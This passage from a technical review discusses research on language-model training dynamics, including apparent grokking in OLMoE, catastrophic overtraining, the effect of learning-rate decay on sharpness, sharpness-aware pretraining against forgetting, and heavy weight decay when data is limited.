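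Grouping questions by when they become consistently correct can also create a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose a model never learns and guesses at random on 10,000 four-option questions at each of ten checkpoints. The chance that it gets a question wrong at the eighth checkpoint and right at the ninth and tenth is 3/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 4.7%. Accuracy on the roughly 470 questions in this group would be around 25% for the first seven checkpoints, 0% at the eighth and 100% at the last two. OLMoE did learn, so some of its improvement is real, but the sudden rise in the curves is not evidence of grokking.

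The choice of groups could also explain part of the delay. Li and colleagues concentrate on samples memorised early, because more checkpoints remain afterwards. If a group is memorised by the second checkpoint and an unrelated leap is equally likely at any of the ten, the leap will come later 80% of the time. A better test would compare the pairs with randomly matched groups, keep the questions the model ends up getting wrong, and measure the loss on text the model has never seen. It would also need more checkpoints to distinguish a lasting change from mode-hopping.

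Their results on routing don't depend on how they selected questions. They tracked which experts handled training samples whose loss had levelled off. The routes for different samples became more alike, and each sample's route became more consistent from layer to layer. This suggests that the model's internal processing kept changing after the loss had settled.

Li and colleagues also report that the routing measures correlate strongly with benchmark scores. But any two quantities that rise steadily over ten checkpoints will correlate, so this doesn't show that the routing changes made the model more general.

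### When more training makes fine-tuning harder

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer pretraining improves a model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of three public models to follow instructions or to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task, then tested the fine-tuned model on ten general benchmarks.

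OLMo-1B kept improving as pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on several reasoning and knowledge tests. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

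They did not find the effect in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. After 3 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-weight model had received about 3,000 tokens per weight, while the larger models had received only about 430. The larger models may be less vulnerable to the effect, or they may not have trained for long enough to show it.

The proposed cause is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Suppose extra training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95, but fine-tuning then raises the loss by 0.15 instead of 0.05. The loss after fine-tuning is 3.10 instead of 3.05.

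To test this, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also harmed these predictions more in models that had trained longer. A smaller fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

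They also proved a version of the effect for two-layer linear networks, which learn the strongest features of the data first. Noise of variance γ² disturbs the weights used for each feature the network has learned. In a network with d inputs, learning a feature of strength s changes the loss after noise by about

(2dγ² − s) × s

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15. Learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1, because the extra damage from noise outweighs the benefit of learning the feature. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so more training eventually makes the noisy network worse.

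These findings seem to conflict with those of Liu, Xie and others on training past the minimum loss. Springer and colleagues reply that models trained on web text rarely reach that minimum.

### The role of the learning rate

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that lowering the learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives catastrophic overtraining by making the model sharper. Sharpness here is how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to its weights. The learning rates of SmolLM3 and Apertus were constant for most of training. Sharpness stayed level during that period and rose steeply when the rate fell.

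In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning grew at the same time, and fine-tuning also changed the model's representations more. Rofin and colleagues measured this change by the angle between the main directions of the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They also tried CKA but found it too noisy. They say their evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that the lower learning rate caused the sharpening.

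Their account doesn't fully explain the controlled experiments, where every run ended with a learning rate of zero but longer runs were still more sensitive. Longer runs may be more sensitive because they also spend more steps at low learning rates, which gives them more time to sharpen. Separating the two explanations would require runs that vary the number of tokens and the length of the low-rate phase independently.

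Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the learning rate more directly. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, either at a constant rate after a short warm-up or with one of six decaying schedules. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure, with benchmark differences in points:

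| Model | Pretraining loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The models trained at a constant learning rate performed worse than those trained at a decaying rate before fine-tuning, but slightly better afterwards. The Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, was about two to three times as high with a decaying rate. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-weight model, the correlation between the trace and performance after fine-tuning was −0.71. This is limited evidence that flatness caused the improvement, because there were only a few schedules and the differences in performance were small. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning at a lower rate removes the extra loss from fluctuations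 across steep valleys without losing what the model had learned.

The results also count against the conjecture that training keeps moving language models towards flatter solutions. The models became sharper under decaying learning-rate schedules, and sharpness stayed about level during the constant-rate phases that Rofin and colleagues studied.

### Flatter models forget less

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, made language models flatter and measured how much they forgot. For small changes to the weights, they approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

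increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

where curvature is measured along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Halving the curvature halves the damage, while halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights using either SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. In one comparison, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM, though both models performed equally well on the code. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining and remained when the two models started with the same pretraining loss, so SAM did not help merely by slowing training down. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction increased with more pretraining tokens under both methods, but more slowly with SAM.

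The researchers then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion using SAM. Its average benchmark score before fine-tuning was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard method. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset and by 22% on another, but it did not help with a music dataset. The SAM model also lost 40% less performance when the researchers compressed each weight to 4 bits.

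These experiments are stronger evidence for a benefit from flatness than most of the image-classification results, although SAM still changes the whole path of training. The benefit is also different, because the flatter models were no better at predicting new text before fine-tuning but kept more of their abilities afterwards.

The rescaling objection matters less for this kind of benefit. Two weight settings can compute the same function but respond differently when their weights are later changed by the same amount. Sharpness in the original weights can therefore help predict forgetting, even if it doesn't predict how well the unmodified network generalises.

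### Repeating data with strong weight decay

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies language-model training when data is limited but computation is not. Repeating the data more often or enlarging the model eventually caused overfitting. Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value prevented this, and the loss on new text then fell steadily as models grew.

With 200 million training tokens, the best method also combined the predictions of several models. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data, or about 1 billion tokens, to match this method's estimated limit. That limit was estimated by extending the trend to unlimited model size and number of models, so no trained model reached it. The methods also improved downstream benchmark performance by 9%.

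This supports Branwen's expectation that strong regularisation can make large models useful on small datasets. It doesn't show that the models switched from memorisation to general algorithms, because a steady fall in loss can also come from better estimates of many ordinary patterns. Running tests like those of Wen and colleagues throughout training could help distinguish these explanations.

*q0* (2026) uses an approach closer to catapulting. It trains on the same data many times while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls and weight decay moves in the opposite direction. It saves a model from each cycle and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the models that help most on held-out text, rather than looking for one general solution. Better combined predictions therefore wouldn't show that any one model had learned a more general representation.
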